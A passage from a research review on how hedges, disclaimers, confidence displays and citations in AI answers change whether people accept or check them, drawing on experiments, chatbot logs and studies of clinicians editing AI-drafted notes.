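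The experiment on medical questions supports the claim that hedges reduce agreement with the model's answers, but it only tentatively supports the claim that the reduction is concentrated on wrong answers. It cannot test whether people who reject a wrong answer replace it with a correct one, because anyone who rejects a wrong "yes" must answer "no", which is correct. With multiple-choice questions, people can reject one wrong answer and choose another, and in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people who departed from the model's answer were usually wrong themselves.

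A hypothetical example shows why the fall in acceptance has to be concentrated among wrong answers. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI's help, and hedges reduce the share of the AI's answers that the person accepts from 90% to 80%.

| | AI is right on | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Person is correct on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 50 | 45 | 45 | 90 | 50 |
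| Hedges, equal fall on right and wrong answers | 50 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| No hedges | 80 | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
| Hedges, equal fall on right and wrong answers | 80 | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| Hedges, larger fall on wrong answers | 80 | 70 | 10 | 80 | 80 |

When the AI is right half the time, accuracy doesn't change if the person's rate of agreement falls equally for right and wrong answers. When the AI is right on 80 questions, the same fall gives the person six fewer correct answers. The bottom row has the same total agreement as the row above it but 12 more correct answers.

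More generally, let *q* be the share of questions the AI gets right. Let *a* be the fall in agreement with its right answers, *b* the fall in agreement with its wrong ones, and *s* the chance that someone who drops a wrong answer finds the right one. The change in the person's accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,s\,b - q\,a.$$

For yes-or-no questions, *s* is 1. In the medical experiment, an impersonal hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right, so *a* is 11.7 points. It raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong, so *b* is 15.2 points. With *q* at 0.5, the hedge raises overall accuracy by about 1.8 points. It has no net effect when the AI is right about 57% of the time, and it lowers overall accuracy by 9 points when the AI is right 90% of the time. For first-person hedges, the break-even point is around 70%.

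This is rough arithmetic on noisy estimates, and people might treat a more accurate assistant differently. But the assistant in this experiment was designed to be right only half the time, which is close to the best case for making readers warier. Most answers people get from a current model are probably right, so a randomly placed hedge would do harm.

### When the hedge lands on the errors

Random hedges still helped a little on the medical questions because readers could look things up and then reject more of the wrong answers than the right ones. A hedge can also help if it appears mostly on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with 210 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants looked at recordings of a puzzle in which a person tells an AI which piece to place ("the pink spiral piece"), and judged from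 that person's point of view whether to accept each move. The AI's moves were right 36% of the time.

In most conditions participants could not see the AI's board and had to judge from its message. The researchers kept the moves the same and changed the message:

| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The same, with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
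| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges wherever the model's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% |

With the original messages, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. Describing the piece helped a good deal, because people could compare the description with the instruction. Hedging the wrong moves cut acceptance of them by another 21 points. The hedges also seem to have lowered acceptance of right moves by about 5 points, although none of those moves carried a hedge. Different people saw the two versions, so this difference may be due to chance.

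The hedges in the last row are the only ones a real product could use, because the others require someone to know in advance which moves are wrong. To place them, the researchers asked the model how likely each available piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when the probabilities were widely spread. On the moves in this study, the model's confidence separated right from wrong no better than chance. Compared with the description alone, these hedges lowered acceptance of right moves by 18.5 points and of wrong moves by only 7. If a good decision means accepting a right move or declining a wrong one, roughly 56% of decisions were good with descriptions alone, 67% with hedges on known errors and 54% with the model's own hedges. Poelitz and colleagues treat this last condition as exploratory, but the result matches the formula's prediction for a hedge that carries no information.

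The hedges that models produce without prompting lie somewhere between these two cases. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of factual errors in language models, found hedges on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. A hedge is therefore some sign that an answer is wrong, but about three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge to warn readers.

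Combining these rates with the results of the medical experiment gives a rough estimate of the benefit. At these rates, about 444 of every 1,000 answers were wrong, and hedges appeared on about 110 of the wrong answers and 62 of the right ones. If readers reacted as they did to impersonal hedges on medical questions, they would avoid about 17 errors and make about 7 new ones, for a net gain of 10 correct decisions per 1,000 answers. Placing hedges more accurately would increase that gain far more than wording them more strongly, since stronger wording would also cause more errors on right answers.

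### How much doubt to express

*Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025) tested how the degree of doubt in an AI's suggestions affects people. In the study, 156 people played Codenames, a game in which players guess words from a clue, with help from an AI that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Trust, satisfaction and performance were best with medium uncertainty, whether or not the AI was accurate.

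The medium-uncertainty version, which did best, may have contained no hedge. The project's summary describes medium uncertainty as "expressed in plain text", which could mean a sentence with neither "I'm sure that" nor "It could be". If so, the result doesn't support hedging moderately. The higher trust may also be a problem, because people who trust a style more even when the AI is inaccurate may accept its errors. Performance is the most useful of the three measures, but a single score doesn't show whether people accepted more good suggestions or rejected more bad ones.

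The same ambiguity affects a larger experiment on beliefs. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people in the United States to judge factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI's response. "Low confidence" responses contained hedges such as "I'm not sure", "high confidence" ones contained words such as "undoubtedly", and "medium confidence" ones had neither. The researchers also varied how detailed the responses were.

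Across both tasks, plain responses shifted beliefs toward the AI's position the most, by an average of 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for emphatic responses and 10.6 for hedged ones. People were also more likely to change sides after a plain response than after a hedged one, while emphatic responses had no significant advantage over hedged ones. Rathi and colleagues likewise report that people rely more on answers introduced with a plain "The answer is" than on answers with strong markers of certainty. So removing a hedge can make an answer more persuasive even if the new wording isn't emphatic.

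The AI was always right about the factual claims in this experiment, although participants didn't know it. Their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its responses. Every hedge on a factual claim was therefore misplaced, and making people less receptive could only reduce their accuracy. Across both tasks, people moved away from the AI's position in 22.7% of cases after a hedged response and 17.6% after a plain one. Wu and colleagues suggest that doubt may erode trust and lead people to dismiss the response. Because the AI gave no wrong factual answers, the study can't show whether hedges protect people from such answers.

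Other ways of showing doubt can also change how much people agree with an AI without improving their judgement. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more, but there was no sign that they got better at detecting its errors.

### The same hedge in a different conversation

A phrase that works in one setting may not work in another. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game with several AI agents. Players saw only the opening of each reply, as in the bilingual study described earlier, which borrowed this method. They earned points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero if they chose to look the answer up later. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants.

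One experiment compared two agents that used the same moderate phrases, but one otherwise sounded certain ("Undoubtedly it's") and the other doubtful ("It could be"). People relied on the moderate phrases about 5 percentage points more often when the doubtful agent used them, and for "I'm pretty sure it's" the difference was 20%. Yet they rated that agent as less competent, and only 39.8% wanted to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident one. People seem to judge a phrase partly by comparison with whatever else the agent says. If a developer makes a model hedge more often, people may start to read its moderate phrases as endorsements of its answers.

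Reliance on weak phrases such as "I think it might be" also varied by subject, at 14.6% of questions about college mathematics and 6.2% of those about philosophy. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because people expect machines to be good at calculation. In the remaining experiment, one agent opened half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" Reliance rose by only 1.7 points on average, but it rose most among people who came to see the friendlier agent as more competent. That link is a correlation, so the greeting may not have caused it.

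Reliance on weak phrases was much lower in the trivia game than agreement with hedged answers in the medical experiment, which stayed above 70%. But looking something up in the game took no time, and players saw no answer that might have seemed plausible. On the medical questions, checking took effort, the answer came with an explanation and links, and people who checked a correct answer before giving it still counted as agreeing. The low figures from the game probably overstate how often hedges lead people to look elsewhere in ordinary use.

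### How far the results carry over

All these experiments used AI replies that were fixed in advance, so when the AI said "I'm not sure", people couldn't ask what it was unsure about. Asking a follow-up question might be the best use of a hedge, particularly for someone who can't judge the evidence alone. In the puzzle study, people could choose to ask for an explanation, but the AI never gave one, and the study recorded only what people intended to do.

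The experimenters also decided where the hedges went, so they could tell that the hedges caused the change in behaviour. A model's own hedges tend to fall on harder questions, which people would answer differently anyway. But controlling the placement made the relation between hedges and correctness artificial. In the medical experiment the hedges were unrelated to whether the answer was right, in the fact-checking task they were always misplaced, and in one version of the puzzle they always marked a mistake. Participants had little opportunity to find this out, because typical sessions lasted between 20 and 32 minutes, and Wu and colleagues gave no feedback on whether an answer was right. Someone who uses the same assistant every day could learn how reliable its hedges are, or could stop noticing them.

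Mistakes cost participants very little. Kim and colleagues paid a flat $5, Wu and colleagues added a bonus of $1.60 based on accuracy, and points in the trivia game didn't affect pay. A person reading about their own symptoms has more reason to check a doubtful answer. But they may check every answer, which would make the hedge matter less, or be anxious enough to treat "I'm not sure, but it seems like" as bad news.

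It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Wu and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after the response, with the hedge still on the screen. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) describe a slower process: a person takes up a belief from an AI, acts on it, and keeps using it in later reasoning until it feels like their own. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Applied to hedges, this could mean that someone accepts "it might be X" with suitable caution but a week later remembers only X. Researchers could test this by calling participants back after a week and asking what the AI had told them and how sure it had sounded.

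## Hedges that are ignored, and hedges that replace checking

Someone who accepts a hedged answer without checking it may have ignored the hedge, or may have read it and decided that the AI had already weighed the risk, so they didn't need to look the answer up. A comparison with people who see no hedge can distinguish these cases. Readers who ignore the hedge check about as often as people who never saw one. Readers who use the hedge in place of a check look things up less often, and their decisions follow the hedge, so they might accept an answer marked 90% confident and reject the same answer marked 40%.

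Relying on hedges instead of checking answers is sometimes reasonable. In the example of the 1,000 answers, only 3% of the unhedged answers were wrong, too few to make checking them worthwhile. Relying on hedges is a mistake when they are a poor guide to errors, or when a reader skips an easy check of a hedged answer.

### What users type after a hedged answer

Records of ordinary chatbot use offer some evidence on ignored hedges. Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. Nearly two-thirds came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had shared publicly. The rest came from WildChat, whose contributors agreed to let researchers record their conversations with ChatGPT.

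A language model labelled each user message as checking, challenging or accepting the answer. "What is your source?" and "Are you sure?" count as checking. A message that asserts an error or offers a correction counts as challenging, even if the user is mistaken, and so does a message that both asks for a source and offers a correction. A message that carries on without checking or challenging counts as accepting. About a quarter of the pairs were excluded because the answer made no checkable claim or the user didn't respond to it. In the remaining 368,644 pairs, users checked or challenged the answer 28.7% of the time, which Biswas and Lin call the scrutiny rate. A human coder reviewed 200 messages with each label and agreed with 81% of the "accepting" labels, 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels.

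A program that matched words and phrases found expressions of uncertainty in 62% of Grok's answers. It found them in 46.7% of ShareChat's ChatGPT answers from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and in 37.1% of those from other models.

Yet users' next messages differed little between hedged and unhedged answers. After adjusting for topic, model, answer length and position in the conversation, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after a hedged answer, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. In ShareChat alone, the difference in checking was about half a percentage point.

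The pattern varied with what the user had come for. These are the estimated differences between hedged and unhedged answers, in percentage points:

| Opening topic | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Technical help | +1.3 | −2.9 |
| Writing | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| Seeking information | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| Practical guidance | −0.1 | +0.4 |

In technical help, the ratio of checking to challenging was 1.26 times as high after a hedged answer as after an unhedged one. Biswas and Lin describe this as uncertainty favouring checking over challenging, but most of the difference comes from a drop in challenges. The small rise in checking narrowly misses statistical significance once they correct for the number of comparisons they made. Counting both checks and challenges, users questioned hedged technical answers slightly less often than unhedged ones. Perhaps a user who reads "this may be a caching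 problem" treats it as something to try, and has less reason to object when it doesn't work.

These small differences don't establish that users mostly ignore hedges. The logs don't record source clicks or private doubts, and they leave out every answer that received no reply, so they miss any user who read "I'm not sure" and closed the chat to look elsewhere. The program also counted a hedge anywhere in an answer, including a "may" in a side remark that the user had no reason to care about. When the coder reviewed about 20 of the matches, only 72% were real expressions of uncertainty. False matches would make the effect of hedges look smaller than it is.

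Models tend to hedge on harder questions, which could make the effect look larger instead. Hedging and checking are weakly correlated in the logs, but this doesn't show that one causes the other.

Conversations also varied widely around this average. Among conversations with at least five usable exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. Someone who questions nearly every answer, or almost none, may behave the same whether or not an answer contains a hedge.

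### Warnings that appear on every answer

A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" can't help a reader choose which answers to check, and most readers already believe it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, conducted for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Of those surveyed, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about checking, 75% said they checked its output at least some of the time, and 24% said they rarely or never did.

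People who didn't check said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted the AI or that they lacked time. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." When Kelley and colleagues asked people to mark the helpful parts of sample notices, they favored instructions to double-check over statements that AI makes mistakes. The survey measured what people like and what they say they do, but a notice that people dislike could still make them check.

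Experiments suggest that general warnings do little. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies on AI advice and concluded that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they compared. They cite a randomised trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu in which medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice to the same extent with and without the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes". In another experiment they describe, from *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a constant disclaimer reduced overreliance in some settings but didn't generally help people to accept good advice and reject bad advice.

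A warning can also change what people think of an AI without changing its effect on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. A banner stayed above the chat throughout. When it read "This chatbot is AI, not human", it had no detectable effect. A warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it and made it seem less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But it did not significantly weaken users' belief that they had been in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship.

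The estimates don't rule out a small effect on that belief, up to about 0.2 standard deviations. The result is also about flattery and may not carry over to factual errors. After a warning, a user can look up a drug dose but can't look up who was right in an argument with a friend.

People often attribute the weakness of such notices to habituation, where readers stop noticing a warning they have seen many times. This idea comes from research on other kinds of warnings. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) summarises work in which people came to treat repeated warnings as background text, and work on financial disclosures in which readers often overlooked standard wording.

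Todkar also reports "banner blindness" towards AI disclaimers, but the evidence for it is very weak. In the experiment, 52 people read short passages about finance, medicine and AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Todkar infers blindness from the passages about AI, where the average rating was 3.11 with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer. The position of the disclaimer had no significant effect overall. People reported a moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer, so the question can't have measured a disclaimer's influence very well. Each person also saw only a handful of passages in one sitting, whereas habituation to a chatbot's notice would build up over weeks of use.

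People may also stop checking because their experience with AI has led them to trust it. One respondent in the survey by Kelley and colleagues checked at first and grew more trusting after using AI for a long time. That person may still notice the disclaimer but have good reason to think that most answers are right. Someone who has learned that errors are rare could still respond to a new, specific hedge that marks one of the exceptions, whereas someone who no longer notices cautious language would miss it.

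Warnings about something specific have worked better. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research finding that fact-checkers' labels reduce both belief in false content and sharing of it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people caught more of an AI's errors on three different tasks after reading descriptions of where it tended to fail.

In Biswas and Lin's chatbot logs, disclaimers went with more scrutiny than hedges did: the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.47 times as high after an answer with a disclaimer, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.67 times as high. This need not contradict the experiments on general warnings, because the model wrote these disclaimers into particular answers, whereas a general warning is a fixed notice at the edge of the screen. A model may also add disclaimers mainly to answers that users would find unsatisfactory anyway, which would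 explain why challenges rose more than checks.

### When a display of doubt takes the place of a search

If a fixed notice fails because it is too general, more detail about what is uncertain should help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested this with 192 people in the United States, nearly all university graduates and none in medical jobs. They answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI that got four of them right. Each screen showed the AI's answer, links to sources and a Google search panel, and the researchers logged what people clicked.

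One group of 48 saw no measure of uncertainty. The other three groups saw the same answers with uncertainty displayed for different units of text:

- For the whole answer, the model stated a percentage, which appeared as a bar.
- For reasoning steps, the model split its answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, and gave each a percentage. The researchers adjusted these scores and displayed them in an interactive diagram.
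- For single words, the researchers used the probabilities the model had assigned while writing, and shaded uncertain words red.

Models often write a word in several pieces. For a word in *k* pieces with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, the uncertainty score was

$$u = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_i\right).$$

A word split into two pieces with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets a score of 0.4. The score can reflect a choice of wording as well as uncertainty about a fact. If a model splits its probability between "usually" and "typically", whichever word it picks gets a lower probability, even if the model assigns high probability to the rest of the sentence.

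| | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Reported relying on the AI's answer | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3% | 63.5% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI significantly more than people who saw no display. Agreement was 88.6% with shading and 82.7% without it when the AI was right, and 57.3% and 51.7% when it was wrong. Because the AI was right and wrong equally often, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and accuracy stayed about the same. Some participants said the shading showed them what to check, while others called it "visual noise". The shading may also have reassured people, because when two words in a paragraph are red, the rest can look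 certain.

The diagram of reasoning steps reduced checking. People who saw it opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group with no display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Another part of the paper gives lower link figures for the same group, 11.8% of questions when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Twelve of the 48 people in this group gave reasons for not verifying answers, compared with five in the whole-answer group and four in the single-word group. One said the AI had summarised "all key information".

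This result fits substitution, because people who ignored the diagram would have searched about as often as the group without one. Participants who saw the diagram also felt less sure of their own answers than that group did, which normally gives people a reason to look further. The researchers suggest that participants treated the diagram as a kind of internal verification.

The diagram may still have helped people decide which answers to check. Those who saw it searched the web on 33.9% of questions when the AI was wrong and 15.7% when it was right, while the group with no display searched at rates that didn't differ significantly. But the groups took about equally long, so the diagram didn't help people reach the same accuracy faster. Studying it seems to have used up whatever time they saved by searching less.

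Accuracy may also have held steady because checking caught few errors, so skipping it made little difference. The questions were hard, and one participant who reported careful web searches and high confidence got only half of them right. The same diagram might have lowered accuracy on questions that a quick search could settle.

It is hard to tell whether finer detail or the shading and diagrams caused these differences, because each level of detail had its own method of estimating uncertainty and its own display. The researchers defend this by saying that each level calls for a different method in practice. They also chose answers without regard to how well the scores predicted errors. All three displays were added to an answer, so the experiment didn't test a hedge written into a sentence.

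### When "I'm not sure" sends people to the source

*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025), a small study of written hedges, found the opposite effect on checking. Its six participants saw trivia questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which began with "I'm not sure". Each answer had a "View Source" button that led to a page either supporting the answer or unrelated to it. Participants opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others.

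When people opened the source page, they adopted 58% of the answers with a supporting source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. So people who checked seem to have used what they found. But an answer with an unrelated source could still be correct, and Sohn and colleagues don't report whether the hedge led to more correct decisions.

The reported figures are also hard to fit together. Suppose people opened 70% of the unrelated sources under hedged answers, and adopted 16% of those answers. Even if they adopted every answer they didn't check, their overall rate would be

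$$0.70 \times 0.16 + 0.30 \times 1 \approx 41\%,$$

while the paper reports 50%. The figures can agree only if people opened unrelated sources less often than supporting ones, which they couldn't tell apart before clicking, or if they treated unrelated sources more leniently after a hedge. With six participants, an odd pattern like this could arise by chance, and so could much of the difference between 70% and 30%.

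In a much larger study, *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 chatbot users in the United States one screenshot each of an answer about gardening, mathematics or a drug dose. Some screenshots carried a "high confidence" or "low confidence" label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons. Others expressed doubt in the answer itself, with a sentence such as "Not many sources list these same instructions" and advice to double-check. Participants rated the answer, but the researchers didn't record whether anyone looked anything up to check it.

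The effects were small. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, although one of the wrong answers advised watering a snake plant every day. After participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust.

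Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight other users suggest how the same indicator could either prompt a check or replace one. One person said a confidence level would help determine "how much research I should put in myself". Another took high confidence to mean the AI had already verified the answer, so there was no need to verify it again. Others thought a percentage meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings during the interview. A reader who thinks "85%" means the answer has been checked has less reason to check it than one who thinks 15 in 100 such answers will be wrong.

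### Why the results differ

The studies' set-ups probably explain part of the contrast between the diagram and the written hedge. The six people in the citation study had one button to press and couldn't search elsewhere, which made checking easy and may have hinted at what the researchers were looking for. Each of them also saw answers with and without the hedge, so "I'm not sure" stood out. In the display experiment, everyone outside the comparison group saw some measure of uncertainty on every answer. Earlier evidence also suggests that a written hedge has a weaker effect than the citation study found. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on medical questions, hedges didn't significantly raise the share of people who searched or read sources.

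The material that accompanies an expression of doubt may also matter. "I'm not sure" gives readers a reason to look elsewhere and nothing more to read. With the diagram, they could work through scored arguments for and against the answer and feel that they had examined the matter. Blanchard and colleagues draw a similar distinction between sources, which make checking easier, and explanations, which can make an answer feel complete. They cite a later experiment by Kim, Liao and others in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones.

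Results from the group that saw one score for the whole answer give this account some support. These people saw a number without arguments, and they did not check significantly less than people with no display, so the number itself is unlikely to have replaced the search. The methods and layouts also differed, so other explanations remain possible, such as the effort of using an interactive diagram.

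If the explanation is right, ordinary chatbot answers fall between the two cases, because they often contain a short hedge surrounded by several paragraphs of the same model's reasoning. The hedge gives readers a reason to check, but the reasoning may satisfy them before they check anything. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations also offset part of a hedge's effect on people's confidence.

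## How clinicians treat doubt in AI text

Clinicians are better able than most chatbot users to act on a hedge, because they often know enough to judge a doubtful claim themselves and can order a test when they don't. They also write hedges every day, since a medical record has to show what is still uncertain. Du and colleagues explain that diagnostic doubt conveys how strong the evidence is, whether other diagnoses remain open and whether the patient needs more tests. A machine summary that drops a single hedging word can lose all of this information.

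*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine" and described phrases such as "low suspicion" as a form of legal protection. For example, if a patient with chest pain turns out to have a pulmonary embolism, a note that says "low suspicion for pulmonary embolism" shows that the doctor considered the diagnosis and didn't rule it out. The interviews don't establish that such phrases help in court.

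Hedging for legal protection can make hedges less informative. A doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to write "low suspicion" in every note, and the next reader learns little from it about any one patient. The clinicians in the interviews also wanted AI drafts to hedge by default, and expected this to save them corrections. Readers would learn little about any one patient from those default hedges either.

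Clinicians may read an AI's advice before making a decision, edit a note an AI drafted, or give patients text an AI helped write. Most of the evidence is about clinicians reading AI advice, but nearly all the experiments use numbers, labels or citations rather than hedges within sentences. One very large study covers clinicians editing AI drafts at work. There is hardly any evidence on how patients understand hedges in AI-drafted text.

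### Editing an AI's draft

An ambient documentation system turns a clinician's conversation with a patient into a draft note, which the clinician corrects and signs. University of California Health began piloting two commercial systems in its outpatient clinics in late 2023. Zhou and colleagues compared 62,811 sections of the drafts, such as the patient's history or the assessment and plan, with the same sections of the final notes.

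A program paired each draft sentence with a similar sentence in the final note. If the two were not nearly identical, it counted the words that differed as replaced text, as when "the patient has viral infection" became "the patient likely has viral infection". It then searched the replaced text for 536 hedging terms.

| Hedging terms in the replaced text | Sections |
|---|---|
| None before or after editing | 52,920 |
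| Only after editing | 4,803 |
| Only before editing | 3,135 |
| Both before and after | 1,953 |

Three reviewers labelled each term as moving a text towards doubt (+1), towards certainty (−1) or neither (0). A section's score was the total for the terms the clinician added minus the total for the terms the clinician removed. Overall, 3,440 sections moved towards doubt, 2,516 moved towards certainty and 612 had hedging edits that cancelled out. Edits to both companies' drafts tended towards doubt. On average, dermatologists' edits moved furthest towards doubt, while endocrinologists' edits moved towards certainty.

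Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians tended to make the text they rewrote more tentative, but the added length can account for nearly all of the extra hedges. Hedging terms in the replaced text rose from 6,990 to 10,381 (49%), while the average amount of replaced text per section rose from 3.8 to 5.45 words (43%). The rate of hedging terms therefore barely changed, from about 2.9 per 100 words before editing to 3.0 after. In the 9,891 sections with a hedging term in either version, the rate fell slightly, from 5.5 to 5.3.

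The count of sections moving towards doubt has the same weakness. The list contains 386 terms for doubt and only 46 for certainty, so a clinician who adds ordinary detail is more likely to add a term for doubt than one for certainty. A longer passage will tend to score as more doubtful even if the clinician is no less sure of the diagnosis.

The list also includes "if" and "or", which often express no doubt. For example, "return if the fever comes back" is an instruction, and "take with food or milk" offers a choice. The ten most common swaps of one term for another occurred 290 times in total, and 199 of those involved "if" or "or". The other 91 changed "likely" to "possibly" or "possible", which weakens a claim. The scoring would miss these changes because it gives every term for doubt the same value, so replacing one with another leaves the score at zero.

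Clinicians reworded 52,542 sentences, far fewer than the 216,199 they deleted or the 165,939 they inserted. The inserted text contained 77,981 hedging terms, but Zhou and colleagues give no matching count for the deleted sentences. The study therefore does not show whether the signed notes as a whole expressed more doubt than the drafts.

The hedges clinicians added to AI text are evidence that they don't routinely remove doubt, at least from the passages they reword. The edits alone don't show whether those hedges were justified. A doctor may add "likely" because the software overstated what she said, because a test result is still missing, or because she wants legal protection. Comparing the edited claims with the patients' eventual diagnoses would help separate these reasons.

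Clinicians do not necessarily hedge more than models overall. *Green Shielding* (2026) compared their diagnostic styles and reports that clinicians used fewer explicit markers of uncertainty and left more to inference. Diagnostic answers and medical records have different purposes, and only the records are likely to matter in a lawsuit.

### When a citation supports the advice

Edited notes don't show whether an AI's doubt changed a clinician's decision. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied decisions directly, with 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. The physicians first answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from an AI system that searches guidelines and a textbook, and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer,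 then kept or changed their own.

Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those who had been right resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. These are the two shares defined earlier as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both depended heavily on how the physicians had judged the citations:

| Physician's judgement of the citations | Adopted correct advice after being wrong | Resisted wrong advice after being right |
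|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases and kept it in the other 8 (34.8%, 95% confidence interval 17.2% to 52.6%). With so few cases, the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers also didn't assign supporting citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it, although the instructions told them to judge the passage and the answer separately.

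The experiment tests citations, not hedges. The AI gave only the letter of its chosen option, with no wording to express doubt. But chatbots often combine the two, for example by writing that a rash "may be rosacea" and linking to a guideline on rosacea, and the results suggest that the citation may counteract the hedge.

It was reasonable for the physicians to give citations some weight. On 192 questions, three physicians rated the passages, and Chanda and colleagues went by the majority. The AI was right on 143 of the 154 questions where a citation seemed supportive, and on 25 of the other 38. So a citation seemed to support 11 of its 24 wrong answers and 143 of its 168 right ones, and seeing support should multiply the odds that the answer is wrong by

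$$\frac{11/24}{143/168} \approx 0.54.$$

The rates reported in *Wrong with Confidence* suggest that a hedge multiplies the odds of error by about 2.2. If both figures applied to this AI, which was wrong on 12.5% of the questions, and hedges and citations were independent, the chance of error would be about 24% for an answer with a hedge, 7% with a supporting citation, and 15% with both. The citation would cancel most of the hedge's effect, and a physician who noticed only the citation would estimate the risk at about half its actual level.

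The physicians in the table seem to have relied on citations more than this. Chanda and colleagues report that physicians did not reliably distinguish passages containing the fact needed to answer the question from passages that were only about the right disease or drug. A bare "possibly" may do little when a passage is only on topic, because the passage seems to resolve the doubt. A hedge about the citation itself, such as "this guideline covers the drug but not its use in pregnancy", would show the physician what is missing. Nobody in this experiment saw such a hedge. A test would need to give physicians the same answers with and without the hedge, and with sources that either prove the answer or only match its topic.

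Physicians don't always rely on AI this much. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a web-based experiment, dermatologists adopted correct advice in only 10% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 85.6% of the cases where they had been right. Because they were already ignoring most of this wrong advice, a hedge that encouraged more caution would have given them little extra protection.

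### Confidence scores on medical images

Few trials have tested the effect of showing clinicians how sure an AI is. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies that were published up to May 2025 and had at least 30 clinicians. Two tested the effect of showing the AI's certainty, three used language models, and three concerned triage or risk assessment. In one of the two studies on certainty, diagnosis improved when clinicians saw how certain the AI was, but they did worse when it was highly certain. In the other, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not clinicians with less experience.

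*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) gives more detail on low confidence, from a smaller experiment. In it, 28 health professionals in the United States, most of them radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images alone, ten with the AI's diagnosis, and then three more sets of ten in which the AI also gave a percentage for each possible diagnosis. A top percentage below 90% counted as low confidence.

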